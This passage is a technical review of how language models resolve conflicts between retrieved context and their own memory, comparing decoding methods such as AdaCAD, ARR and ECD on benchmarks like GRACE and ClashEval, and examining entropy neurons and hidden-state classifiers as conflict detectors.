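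Evidence about only one source can change the odds that the context is right. Suppose that in 80% of conflicts where memory is right, and 20% of those where the context is right, the model gives the same closed-book answer in all six samples. Six matching answers then multiply the odds for the context by 0.2 ÷ 0.8, which turns prior odds of 2 to 1 for the context into 2 to 1 for memory. In a system that reads from a well-kept database, the prior odds might be 18 to 1 for the context, and after the same evidence they would still favor the context at 4.5 to 1.

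Pham and Tran prove that if a statistic has the same distribution in conflicts whether the context or the model's memory is right, no rule that uses it can beat the best rule that ignores it. The proof also covers rules like AdaCAD, which move probability towards the context as the statistic rises. Such a rule does harm if the context is right in fewer than half of the conflicts and less often than memory.

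The symmetry of the divergence doesn't imply the premise of equal distributions. Symmetry guarantees equal values only for conflicts that are exact mirror images, and real conflicts may not be. A model that is wrong may give its answer a lower probability than a model that is right. If a correct document lowers the probability of a wrong answer from 0.6 to 0.05, the divergence is 0.28 bits. If a false document lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.95 to 0.05, the divergence is 0.71 bits. If most conflicts are like these two, a large divergence is a reason to trust the model's memory. The premise therefore needs to be tested by experiment.

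### The same question with a right and a wrong context

To test the premise, Pham and Tran built GRACE, a benchmark whose contexts consist of facts from Wikidata. Each question comes with four versions of the context: one has the correct fact, one lacks it, one has a wrong fact in its place, and one has both. For "What award did John Steinbeck receive?", the wrong fact is the Alabama Hall of Fame. The model's closed-book answer stays the same because the question does, so any change in the output must come from the context.

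They ran AdaCAD on 675 questions with Llama 3.1 8B and recorded α at the first token of each response. The released code uses natural logarithms, so α can't exceed 0.693, although Wang and colleagues give its range as 0 to 1. Between 52% and 59% of the responses began directly with a name, depending on the version of the context. Among these, α was 0.069 higher when the context gave the wrong fact than when it gave the right one for the same question. Across all responses, the difference was 0.051, and α identified wrong contexts with an AUROC of only 0.60.

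When the context was wrong and the response began with a name, α averaged 0.375 if the model's closed-book answer was right and 0.367 if it was wrong. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.022 to 0.037. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the second model, both averages were 0.169. AdaCAD therefore pushed towards the wrong context about as strongly when the model's closed-book answer was right as when it was wrong.

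This comparison tests only part of the premise, because the context was wrong in both groups. To choose a source, a system has to distinguish conflicts where only the context is right from conflicts where only the model's memory is right. The direct test would compare α between right contexts for questions the model answered incorrectly from memory and wrong contexts for questions it answered correctly. The difference of 0.069 can't replace that test, because many of the right contexts agree with the model's memory and should have a low divergence for that reason.

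The choice of token also matters. Averaging α over the whole response shrinks the gap between wrong and right contexts to 0.010. It also makes α slightly lower when the model knows the answer (0.154) than when it doesn't (0.171).

The next table covers the 267 questions that Llama answered correctly without a context. In this test, the prompt contains the wrong fact. The "plain reader" is Llama with ordinary decoding and a prompt that allows it to use both the context and its own knowledge.

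| Method | Wrong | No answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reader | 19.9% | 68.2% | 12.0% |
| CAD | 47.9% | 40.8% | 11.2% |
| AdaCAD | 69.7% | 17.6% | 12.7% |

Pham and Tran conclude that amplifying the context turns abstentions into wrong answers, but part of the difference between 19.9% and 69.7% may come from the prompts. The plain reader's prompt included an instruction to reply "INSUFFICIENT" if neither source supported an answer, while CAD and AdaCAD ran with AdaCAD's question-answering prompt. Ordinary decoding with AdaCAD's prompt would separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of amplifying the context.

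The strength of the amplification doesn't explain the pattern either. CAD used a fixed α of 1, higher than AdaCAD's α can ever be, yet it gave fewer wrong answers.

AdaCAD had the best results of any method when the context was right. Given the correct fact for the same 267 questions, it answered 92.8% correctly, compared with 81.1% for the plain reader. Pham and Tran's main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so an abstention counts as zero. On all 675 questions, AdaCAD scored 66.8 with right contexts and −61.5 with wrong ones, while the plain reader scored 55.7 and −19.1.

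If π is the share of contexts that are right, each method's score on a mixture of the two is a straight line:

score = π × (score on right contexts) + (1 − π) × (score on wrong contexts)

The two lines cross where 79% of the contexts are right. AdaCAD is the better choice above that share, and the plain reader is better below it. Any method that ignores π gives such a line, so someone who knows π can do at least as well as any of these methods by picking the one whose line is highest at that value of π.

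These results come from two models and questions that ask for one missing item in a list of facts. The wrong facts are often crude. In 101 of the 675 wrong contexts, the false answer is George Washington, the default in the program that generated the contexts. A well-written false article might have a different effect on both the divergence and the rate of abstention.

### Comparing how certain the two sources are

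The proof covers only symmetric statistics, so an asymmetric one might still be able to choose the right source. Entropy-based weights such as CK-PLUG's, which give memory more influence when the context raises entropy, are asymmetric because they would change if the two distributions were swapped. Pham and Tran note that their proof doesn't cover these weights, and they didn't test whether CK-PLUG's weight depends on which source is right. They ran CK-PLUG on GRACE, where it scored 53.3 with right contexts and −41.3 with wrong ones, below the plain reader in both cases.

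In *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how well several signals identify whether the context or the model's own answer is right. They asked each model three versions of a question without a context, and counted the fact as known if the model got all three right and unknown if it missed all three. They paired unknown facts with correct passages, and known facts with passages in which another name replaced the answer. Checking whether the divergence exceeded 0.5 identified the right side less often than checking whether the context lowered entropy or raised the top token's probability. Checking whether the most probable token had changed was barely better than chance.

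Their method, adaptive regime routing (ARR), uses the top token's probability to choose a direction and the divergence to decide how far to go. It multiplies the document's influence by a factor τ:

log-odds = τa − b

τ is 1 plus the divergence in bits if the context raises the top probability, and 1 minus the divergence otherwise. In the president example, the top probability falls from 95% to 55% and the divergence is 0.24 bits, so τ is 0.76. Trump's probability then drops from 55% to 36%, whereas AdaCAD raised it to 67%.

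The table gives the share of answers that exactly matched the correct one, with 400 questions in each condition:

| Model | Only context right: ordinary | Only context right: ARR | Only memory right: ordinary | Only memory right: ARR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 59.5% | 75.0% | 4.5% | 33.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 91.3% | 88.0% | 5.3% | 22.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.5% | 85.8% | 1.0% | 15.8% |
| Llama 2 13B | 86.5% | 84.3% | 1.8% | 17.0% |

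AdaCAD scored between 0.8% and 3.3% on questions where the model's memory was right but the context was not. Ordinary decoding did almost as badly, so most of the correct answers were lost even without amplification. ARR recovered some of them but still failed on at least two thirds of these questions. It also lowered accuracy where the context was reliable, reducing Qwen2.5's exact-match rate on Natural Questions from 60.4% to 48.4%.

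The design of this test probably helped the asymmetric signals. A model that misses a question three times may have no firm answer, so a correct passage would raise its top probability by supplying one. A name swap leaves behind clues to the original answer, which would hold the top probability down. These signals show which source makes the model more certain, and a fluent false document can make it very certain. ARR would then push the answer further towards the document.

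Sui, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ECD*, replace entropy with the Dirichlet scores that treat large logits as evidence. They multiply the two uncertainties, AU and EU, to get one score without the context, U₀, and one with it, U_c. The weight on the context is:

w = U₀ ÷ (U₀ + U_c)

The method multiplies the change in each logit by w and adds the result to the closed-book logit, so the log-odds in the two-answer model are wa − b. If a document exactly reverses a belief and the two uncertainties are equal, w is ½ and the two answers tie, whichever source is right.

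With Llama 3 8B and passages from a search system, ECD averaged 51.9% on four question sets, against 47.3% for ordinary decoding and 44.7% for CAD. These averages don't show how ECD handles false passages. The constant-shift objection to the Dirichlet scores also applies to ECD's weight.

### Adding a prior and evidence about memory

Pham and Tran's own system collects evidence about the model's memory separately and lets the user state how reliable the context is. It gives the model the question and the retrieved facts and prompts it to write short notes from memory, including whether a given fact is wrong. It does this six times and counts how often each note appears. A small trained network then estimates the probability that each note is true.

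The model then processes the facts and the notes and outputs what each source supports. For the Steinbeck question, it output the Alabama Hall of Fame as the answer from the provided information and the Nobel Prize in Literature as the answer from its own knowledge. A trained classifier then gives each candidate answer a probability P of being correct.

The classifier learned from data in which one context in four was right, so its default prior, π₀, is 0.25. If the user sets a different π, the system adjusts the probability of every answer that comes from the context:

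ln[P′ ÷ (1 − P′)] = ln[P ÷ (1 − P)] + ln[π ÷ (1 − π)] − ln[π₀ ÷ (1 − π₀)]

If an answer has a probability of 0.40 at the default setting, its probability rises to 0.86 when the user sets π to 0.75 and falls to 0.18 when π is 0.1. The system gives the most probable answer if its adjusted probability exceeds 0.5 and otherwise abstains. The threshold is 0.5 because a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains.

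On the four versions of GRACE together, the system scored 45.3 with Qwen and 35.0 with Llama. The best existing methods scored 29.4 and 27.5. When Pham and Tran mixed only right and wrong contexts and set π to the true share of right ones, the lead over the best alternative depended on that share:

| Share of right contexts | Lead with Qwen | Lead with Llama |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25.7 | 10.7 |
| 50% | 21.3 | 4.4 |
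| 99% | 1.5 | 0.7 |

The leads at 99% were not statistically significant, which fits the theory, because following the context is already close to the best policy there. An operator wouldn't know the true share, but a rough guess may be enough, because scores on the four versions together changed by less than two points for any π between 0.1 and 0.5.

Most of the gain came from the notes. Without them, the score fell by 21.7 points with Qwen and 14.4 with Llama. The comparison also favors the system, because the researchers trained parts of it on other GRACE questions and developed it on the same questions they report results for.

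They therefore wrote down their hypotheses and ran a frozen version on 10,942 records from *ClashEval*, 89% of which have an altered document. These are the scores with Llama:

| Method | All | Unaltered documents | Altered documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenRead, which ignores the document | −9.5 | −9.1 | −9.5 |
| Pham and Tran's system (π = 0.25) | −29.1 | 44.8 | −38.6 |
| Plain reader | −40.2 | 75.3 | −55.0 |
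| CK-PLUG | −41.3 | 72.2 | −55.9 |
| CAD | −44.9 | 71.1 | −59.8 |
| AdaCAD | −50.4 | 78.9 | −67.0 |
| Token-probability rule from *ClashEval* | −55.9 | 76.6 | −72.9 |

AdaCAD again did better than the plain reader when the document was right and worse when the document was wrong. The researchers added CAD and AdaCAD only after the planned test. The last row shows the rule from Wu and colleagues, which compares the token probabilities of the two answers. The rule improved GPT-4o's accuracy in their experiments. Here it did 15.7 points worse than the plain reader with Llama but 6.2 points better with Qwen.

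With Llama, the system outperformed the plain reader because it answered less often. On altered documents, it answered 51% of the questions, while the plain reader answered 80%, and a slightly larger share of its answers were wrong (88% against 84%). Its classifier, trained on lists of facts, assigned an average probability of 0.49 to answers that were right 18% of the time. With Qwen, the system scored −22.5, far above the plain reader's −53.9 but level with Astute RAG, an existing method.

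The gains disappeared where the model had little relevant knowledge. In a test on US housing law, Qwen's closed-book answers were wrong 60% of the time, and the system scored 2.0, against 11.4 for the plain reader. Setting π to 0.99 raised the system's score to 8.8. On GRACE questions about who owns, leads or belongs to an organization, the system with Qwen also scored 16.1 points below the plain reader when the context was right, because it sometimes used an outdated fact from memory instead.

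Repeated notes also can't expose an error that the model makes every time. In one case, all six runs named John Maynard Smith instead of Nikolaas Tinbergen as the doctoral adviser of the biologist Richard Dawkins. The model also rated this claim likely true when asked to check it on its own.

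## What hidden states record that output entropy does not

A knowledge conflict might change a model's hidden state without changing the entropy of its output. A detector would then work better using the hidden state directly, and how much better depends on what information the model discards between the hidden state and the output.

### From the hidden state to the logits

Almost all current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to a running total. After the last layer, this total is the final hidden state, x. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, describe how it becomes logits. The model first normalises x by subtracting the mean of its entries and dividing by their standard deviation:

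h = [x − mean(x)] ÷ sd(x)

The full formula also has a learned scale and shift. The dot product of the result, h, with each output embedding gives that token's logit.

Normalisation removes the length of x, so doubling every entry doesn't change the logits. A few directions in x also have almost no effect on any logit. Stolfo and colleagues found about a dozen in GPT-2 Small, whose hidden state has 768 entries. But the most information is lost afterwards, when entropy reduces 50,257 token probabilities to a single number.

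The logits lose much less information about the hidden state h than entropy does. There are far more logits than entries in h, so one could reconstruct nearly all of h from the full set. So when a hidden state predicts something that entropy doesn't, the output probabilities may still contain that information in another form, such as which tokens are most likely.

### A memorised code and a contradicting prompt

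Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete (2026) make the strongest claim that entropy misses conflicts, in *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory*. They invented 1,600 entities with names such as E000836 and gave each a random five-digit code. They taught the codes to Qwen2.5-3B through adapters, which are small sets of added weights trained while the original weights stay fixed. Because the codes were random, the researchers knew exactly what the model had learned and what it could not have known.

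The training method made a large difference. When every training question had the same wording, the model recalled all the codes in response to that wording and none when the word order changed. If a prompt gave a different code, the model never output the memorised one. It output the prompt's code in 41% to 99.5% of cases, depending on which parts of the network had the adapter, and otherwise gave neither.

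In the other version, the training questions had 53 wordings, some with irrelevant openings such as a remark about the weather. After this training, an adapter in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, recalled every code however the question was phrased. When the prompt contradicted a code, accuracy on the memorised code fell from about 77% at the first digit to near chance (10%) by the fifth. Entropy stayed flat across the digits, so it did not reflect the drop in accuracy.

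Entropy did differ at the first digit, however, averaging 0.111 over 50 prompts with a conflict and 0.000 over 200 prompts without one. The difference is small compared with the maximum of 3.3 bits for ten digits, but a threshold just above zero might still catch some conflicts. The averages don't show how many. Accuracy on the same 50 prompts was 32%. If this is the accuracy for complete codes, it is hard to reconcile with near-chance accuracy at the last digit. The two results probably come from different prompts or scoring rules.

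A bigger limitation is that this training made the model unable to use its context. It could not repeat a code in the prompt, even for entities it had never learned (0% correct). In the conflicts that matter for retrieval, a model can use either source, but here the prompt disrupted recall without providing a usable alternative. The two-answer model doesn't describe this situation, because a context with no influence should leave the memorised answer intact. The conflict result also comes from a single 3-billion-parameter model and random-digit codes, none of which is more plausible than another.

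### Distance from learned facts

Liang and colleagues explain their results with attractor basins, regions of the space of hidden states towards which the model's computation tends to move. In their account, each learned fact has its own basin. They estimate its center, mᵢ, by averaging the final-layer hidden states for several phrasings of the same question. For a new prompt with hidden state h, they compute the distance to the nearest center:

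δ = minᵢ ‖h − mᵢ‖

All the values in the table come from the position just before the first digit:

| Prompt | Accuracy | Entropy | Distance δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned code, familiar wording | 100% | 0.000 | 22.0 |
| Learned code, new wording | 100% | 0.000 | 34.9 |
| Learned code, prompt gives another | 32% | 0.111 | 102.2 |
| Code never learned | 0% | 0.382 | 133.1 |
| Code never learned, but given in the prompt | 0% | 0.486 | 149.8 |

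The average distance is much larger with a conflict than without one, so δ might detect that a conflict exists. But the conflict prompts contained an extra statement with a code, and any such statement could move the hidden state. A fair test would compare the conflict prompts with prompts of the same form in which the code agrees with the model's memory.

Under conflict, the distance is a weak predictor of whether the answer will be correct. In 96% of these cases, the nearest center belonged to the right entity, whether or not the model gave the right code. No measure taken at the first digit reached an AUROC of 0.75. Liang and colleagues also trained a small network to estimate the distance and then the chance of a correct answer. Its average confidence on conflict prompts was 1.000, the same as for ordinary recall, although only 56% of the answers were right. A hidden-state classifier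 can be as overconfident as the output probabilities.

They also compared the hidden state under conflict with two reference states, a memory reference for the memorised code and a context reference for the code in the prompt. The conflict state stayed closer to the memory reference at every layer and every digit, which is odd if accuracy on the memorised code was collapsing. This may be because the context reference came from the model with its adapter switched off, so part of the distance to it would reflect the adapter rather than the code.

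The evidence on facts the model never learned is stronger. Distance separated learned codes from unlearned ones perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000 against 0.981 for entropy. About 13% of the invented answers had almost no entropy, so an entropy threshold strict enough to reject all the invented answers would also reject 99.5% of the correct ones, while a distance threshold would reject none of the correct ones.

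Computing these distances, though, requires a center for every fact the model has learned, and anyone with that list could check whether the entity's name is on it instead. The separation also depends on the training. When the training used a single wording for all 1,600 codes, the AUROC of the distance measure was 0.434, worse than chance.

Liang and colleagues then tested facts that Qwen2.5-3B had learned in its original training. The model correctly answered 149 of 196 questions about capitals, official languages and continents. Distance had an AUROC of 1.000 and entropy 0.622. But they had built the centers from the 149 correctly answered questions, so each of those questions had its own center nearby and the other 47 did not. When the centers came only from capitals, distance's AUROC fell to 0.528 for continents and 0.171 for languages, while entropy's AUROC for languages was 1.000.

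Their data on larger models give a better reason to distrust low entropy. They looked at wrong answers to TriviaQA questions and counted those with an entropy below 0.1, which requires the top logit to lead the second by more than some threshold g. If these leads follow an exponential distribution with mean Δ, the share of confident errors is

C = exp(−g ÷ Δ)

For Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, g is 5.50 and Δ is 0.86, so the formula predicts that 0.2% of errors are confident. For the version with 14 billion, g is 4.75 and Δ is 3.01, and the predicted share is 21%. The measured shares were 0.3% and about 20%. The larger model answered 32% of the questions wrong, compared with 82% for the smaller one, but it made confident errors on over 6% of all questions, compared with under 0.3%. These questions involved no conflict, so the formula describes how often a model is confidently wrong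 from memory.

### Neurons that change the entropy

Some parts of a model raise or lower entropy while barely affecting which answer it prefers. A neuron in a feed-forward layer adds a fixed vector to the hidden state, scaled by the neuron's activation. Most neurons in the last layer raise some logits and lower others, but the entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues studied add a large vector in directions that hardly affect the logits directly. This makes the hidden state longer, so the normalisation divides it by a larger number and shrinks the differences between logits by about the same factor, as raising the temperature would.

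Suppose x has a length of 10 and an entropy neuron adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to it. The new length is √200, or 14.1, so every difference between logits shrinks by a factor of 1.41 and the ranking of tokens stays the same. If two tokens have almost all the probability and one leads by 4 logits, its lead falls to 2.83, its probability falls from 0.98 to 0.94, and the entropy rises from 0.13 to 0.31 bits.

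To check this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues set individual neurons in GPT-2 Small to their average activity, once with the normalisation's divisor free to change and once with it held fixed. For randomly chosen neurons, holding the divisor fixed did not significantly change the effect on the model's loss. For the six entropy neurons, the effect shrank substantially, in some cases to a small fraction of its original size. They found similar neurons in several other model families, up to Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters.

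They also tested these neurons on repeated text, which is relevant because answering from a document often means copying from it. They gave GPT-2 Small a passage of 100 tokens followed by an exact copy. Entropy dropped in the copy, where the next token is easy to predict. When they kept one entropy neuron from rising above its average activity in the first passage, entropy in the copy fell by up to another 70%. They describe the neuron's role as hedging. By keeping entropy higher, it makes correct predictions slightly worse but avoids a large loss when the model is confidently wrong. Induction heads, the attention heads that detect repetition and predict the token that followed last time, help to activate the neuron.

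Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, tested whether entropy neurons also affect the choice between memory and context. Their prompts state a falsehood and then repeat its beginning, as in "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". They fixed 12 entropy neurons in Phi-1.5, under 0.2% of those in its last feed-forward layer, at their average activity. The table shows how the answers changed, with the average for 100 random sets of neurons in brackets:

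| Answer before | Context's answer after | Memory's answer after | Neither after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context's | 99.5% (99.8%) | 0.3% (0.1%) | 0.2% (0.1%) |
| Memory's | 0.4% (0.2%) | 99.5% (99.7%) | 0.1% (0.1%) |
| Neither | 2.5% (0.3%) | 1.1% (0.2%) | 96.4% (99.5%) |

Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying from the context. The table supports this mostly for prompts where the model had given neither the answer from memory nor the one in the context. When the model had answered from memory, removing the neurons switched only 0.4% of answers to the one in the context, twice the rate for random neurons. The overall effect was larger than that of at least 99% of random neuron sets for Phi-1.5, but only about 91% for Mistral 7B and 92% for Pythia 1.4B.

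These small effects are expected because the models always output the most probable token, and an exact rescaling of the logits never changes which token that is. The few answers that did change must result from something the neurons do besides rescaling. The neurons could have a much larger effect on entropy under conflict, but these metrics count only changed answers.

Entropy therefore depends partly on how strongly the model favors each answer over the others, and partly on a scale that a few neurons adjust. Two prompts can produce the same ranking of answers but different entropies. Entropy still carries some information, because training adjusts the scale so that the model's probabilities fit its training text. But a scale that reflects how often copying succeeds in ordinary text provides little evidence about whether a retrieved page is true or how well the model knows the relevant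 fact.

### Contradictory facts in the training data

Entropy does record some conflicts. *Where Knowledge Collides* studied models that had learned two versions of the same fact by training GPT2-XL further on biographies of 2,000 invented people. Half of them had two biographies that disagreed about their university or employer. A second copy of the model learned about the same people without the contradicting biographies.

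The researchers followed each prediction through the network using the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to the hidden state of an earlier layer. Entropy fell in parallel in both copies until layer 40 of 48. It then kept falling towards 0 in the copy without contradictions but rose towards 1 in the other. Three newer models with 1 to 4 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

This seems to contradict the flat entropy that Liang and colleagues found, but the two-answer model explains at least part of the difference. Two versions of a fact that appear equally often in training should have about equal strength, and an even split has an entropy of 1 bit. With the invented codes, by contrast, training had made one source strong and the other almost unusable.

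*Where Knowledge Collides* concludes that the conflict arises only in the last few layers. The logit lens can't fully establish this, because it shows only what the output step can decode and is less reliable in early layers. Both versions of the fact might already be present in earlier layers in a form that the lens doesn't reveal.

Further experiments show that the answer the model did not give remains available inside it. The researchers took the 30 attention heads that contributed most to that answer and amplified them fivefold. This switched the output to that answer in 84% to 99% of cases with invented biographies, depending on the model, and in 48% to 78% of cases with real facts from *DYNAMICQA*. The method requires knowing the other answer in advance, so it can't be used to discover a conflict.

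Many of the most influential heads supported both answers. After the researchers removed those, an average of only 7 to 14 heads were left for the invented facts and 5 to 11 for the real ones. They also looked for heads that played a leading role in at least half of the conflicts, and replaced their activity with activity from the model trained without contradictions. This changed at most 52% of the answers about invented people and 29% of those about real facts. These results suggest that models have no dedicated mechanism for conflicts that a detector could monitor.

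Zhao and colleagues reported in 2025 that when the context conflicts with a model's memory, the model carries signals from both. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Boer, Brink and Ulmer, 2026) summarises the finding that the two signals travel through largely separate groups of attention heads and neither erases the other. The answer depends on which signal builds up more strongly over the layers. The hidden state could therefore contain evidence of both sources even when the output gives nearly all the probability to one answer.

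### Classifiers that identify the source of an answer

Boer and colleagues tried to read this evidence with a classifier that predicts whether an answer came from the context or from memory. They trained it on AttriWiki, a set of Wikipedia passages, each with a sentence for the model to complete with a name from the passage. They first tested whether the model could supply the name without the passage. If it could, they removed every mention of the name from the passage, so the answer had to come from memory. If it couldn't, they left the name in, so the answer had to come from the context. This method labels examples automatically, and it produced about 24,000 to 27,000 for each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

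The classifier applies logistic regression to an average of the hidden states across layers, with learned weights for each layer. Its F1 score was 0.91 to 0.92 at the first token of the answer and 0.94 to 0.96 at the last token of the name. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect classifier scores 1. The wording of the passages could explain some of this performance, since classifiers given only the text scored 0.65 to 0.68.

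They then applied the classifier to two existing question sets without retraining it, and to prompts designed to mislead it:

| Situation | Source the classifier assigned |
|---|---|
| Answer in the passage, unknown to the model | context in 94% to 99.7% |
| No passage | memory in 97% to 99.9% |
| Answer known to the model, irrelevant passage | memory in 92% |
| Answer known to the model and in the passage | context in 87% |

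A classifier that only detected whether the prompt contained a passage would do well in the top two rows. The third row is better evidence because the prompt contained a passage, but an irrelevant one. In a harder version, the irrelevant passage contained the answer's exact words in an unrelated setting, and the score fell to 0.724. A more complex classifier's score fell to 0.541, close to chance, which suggests that it had mainly learned to spot repeated names.

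The last row can't be checked, because either source could have supplied the answer. These tests also don't include conflicts. AttriWiki deliberately offers the model only one source at a time, so its results don't show what the classifier would do when two usable sources disagree. In that case, one can often tell the source from the answer. If the page names Trump and the model's closed-book answer is Biden, one can check which name it outputs. A source classifier is more useful when nobody has recorded a closed-book answer, or when the model's answer matches neither source.

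Knowing the source also doesn't settle whether the answer is correct, since many answers were wrong even when they came from the appropriate source. Errors were up to 70% more common when the model needed its memory but the classifier attributed the answer to an irrelevant passage, and about 30% more common when the model needed the passage but apparently relied on memory.

### What a hidden-state detector needs

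All these methods need access to the model's internal activity. Researchers have this access for models with public weights, and developers have it for their own models, but customers who receive only text or a few log-probabilities do not. Each model also needs its own classifier. Boer and colleagues note that retraining the model often means training a new classifier, and generating new data if the model's knowledge has changed.

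Classifiers trained on hidden states also need labels. AttriWiki automatically labels the source of an answer, but a classifier that predicts errors, like the one Zhou, Medina and Chawla trained, needs answers that someone has marked as right or wrong. For conflicts, the labels would also have to distinguish cases where the context is right from cases where memory is right. A classifier that learned only to detect disagreement would not show which source is right, a limitation it would share with the divergence between output distributions.

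Training the detector together with the model may damage what the detector is supposed to measure. Liang and colleagues trained a small network on Qwen's hidden states to predict whether an answer would be correct. Its AUROC was 0.953 when the model stayed fixed, but 0.913 when they trained the two together. The distance measure fell further, from 0.994 to 0.728, because joint training had changed the hidden states it relied on.

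A hidden-state classifier is worth this effort only if it does better than a simple score computed from the output. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, compared the two approaches on a related problem. They wrote physics questions in sets of four that differed only in an irrelevant number, such as the floor area of a laboratory in a question about kinetic energy, and tried to predict in which sets this number would noticeably lower the probability of the correct answer. A classifier trained on the hidden states of Qwen2.5 7B had an AUROC of 0.760, while one trained on the same labels but using only token entropy had an AUROC of 0.727. With 135 sets of questions, the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.074 to 0.141, so the hidden states may have offered no advantage.

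The same experiment shows why a good score on one kind of question may not carry over to another. When Mishra and colleagues held out whole areas of physics, the AUROC was still 0.750, but not significantly better than with shuffled labels (p = 0.368). The classifier had also learned almost unrelated directions in the hidden state for irrelevant numbers with the same unit as the answer and for those with a different unit. A detector trained on swapped names could fail in the same way on well-written false articles.
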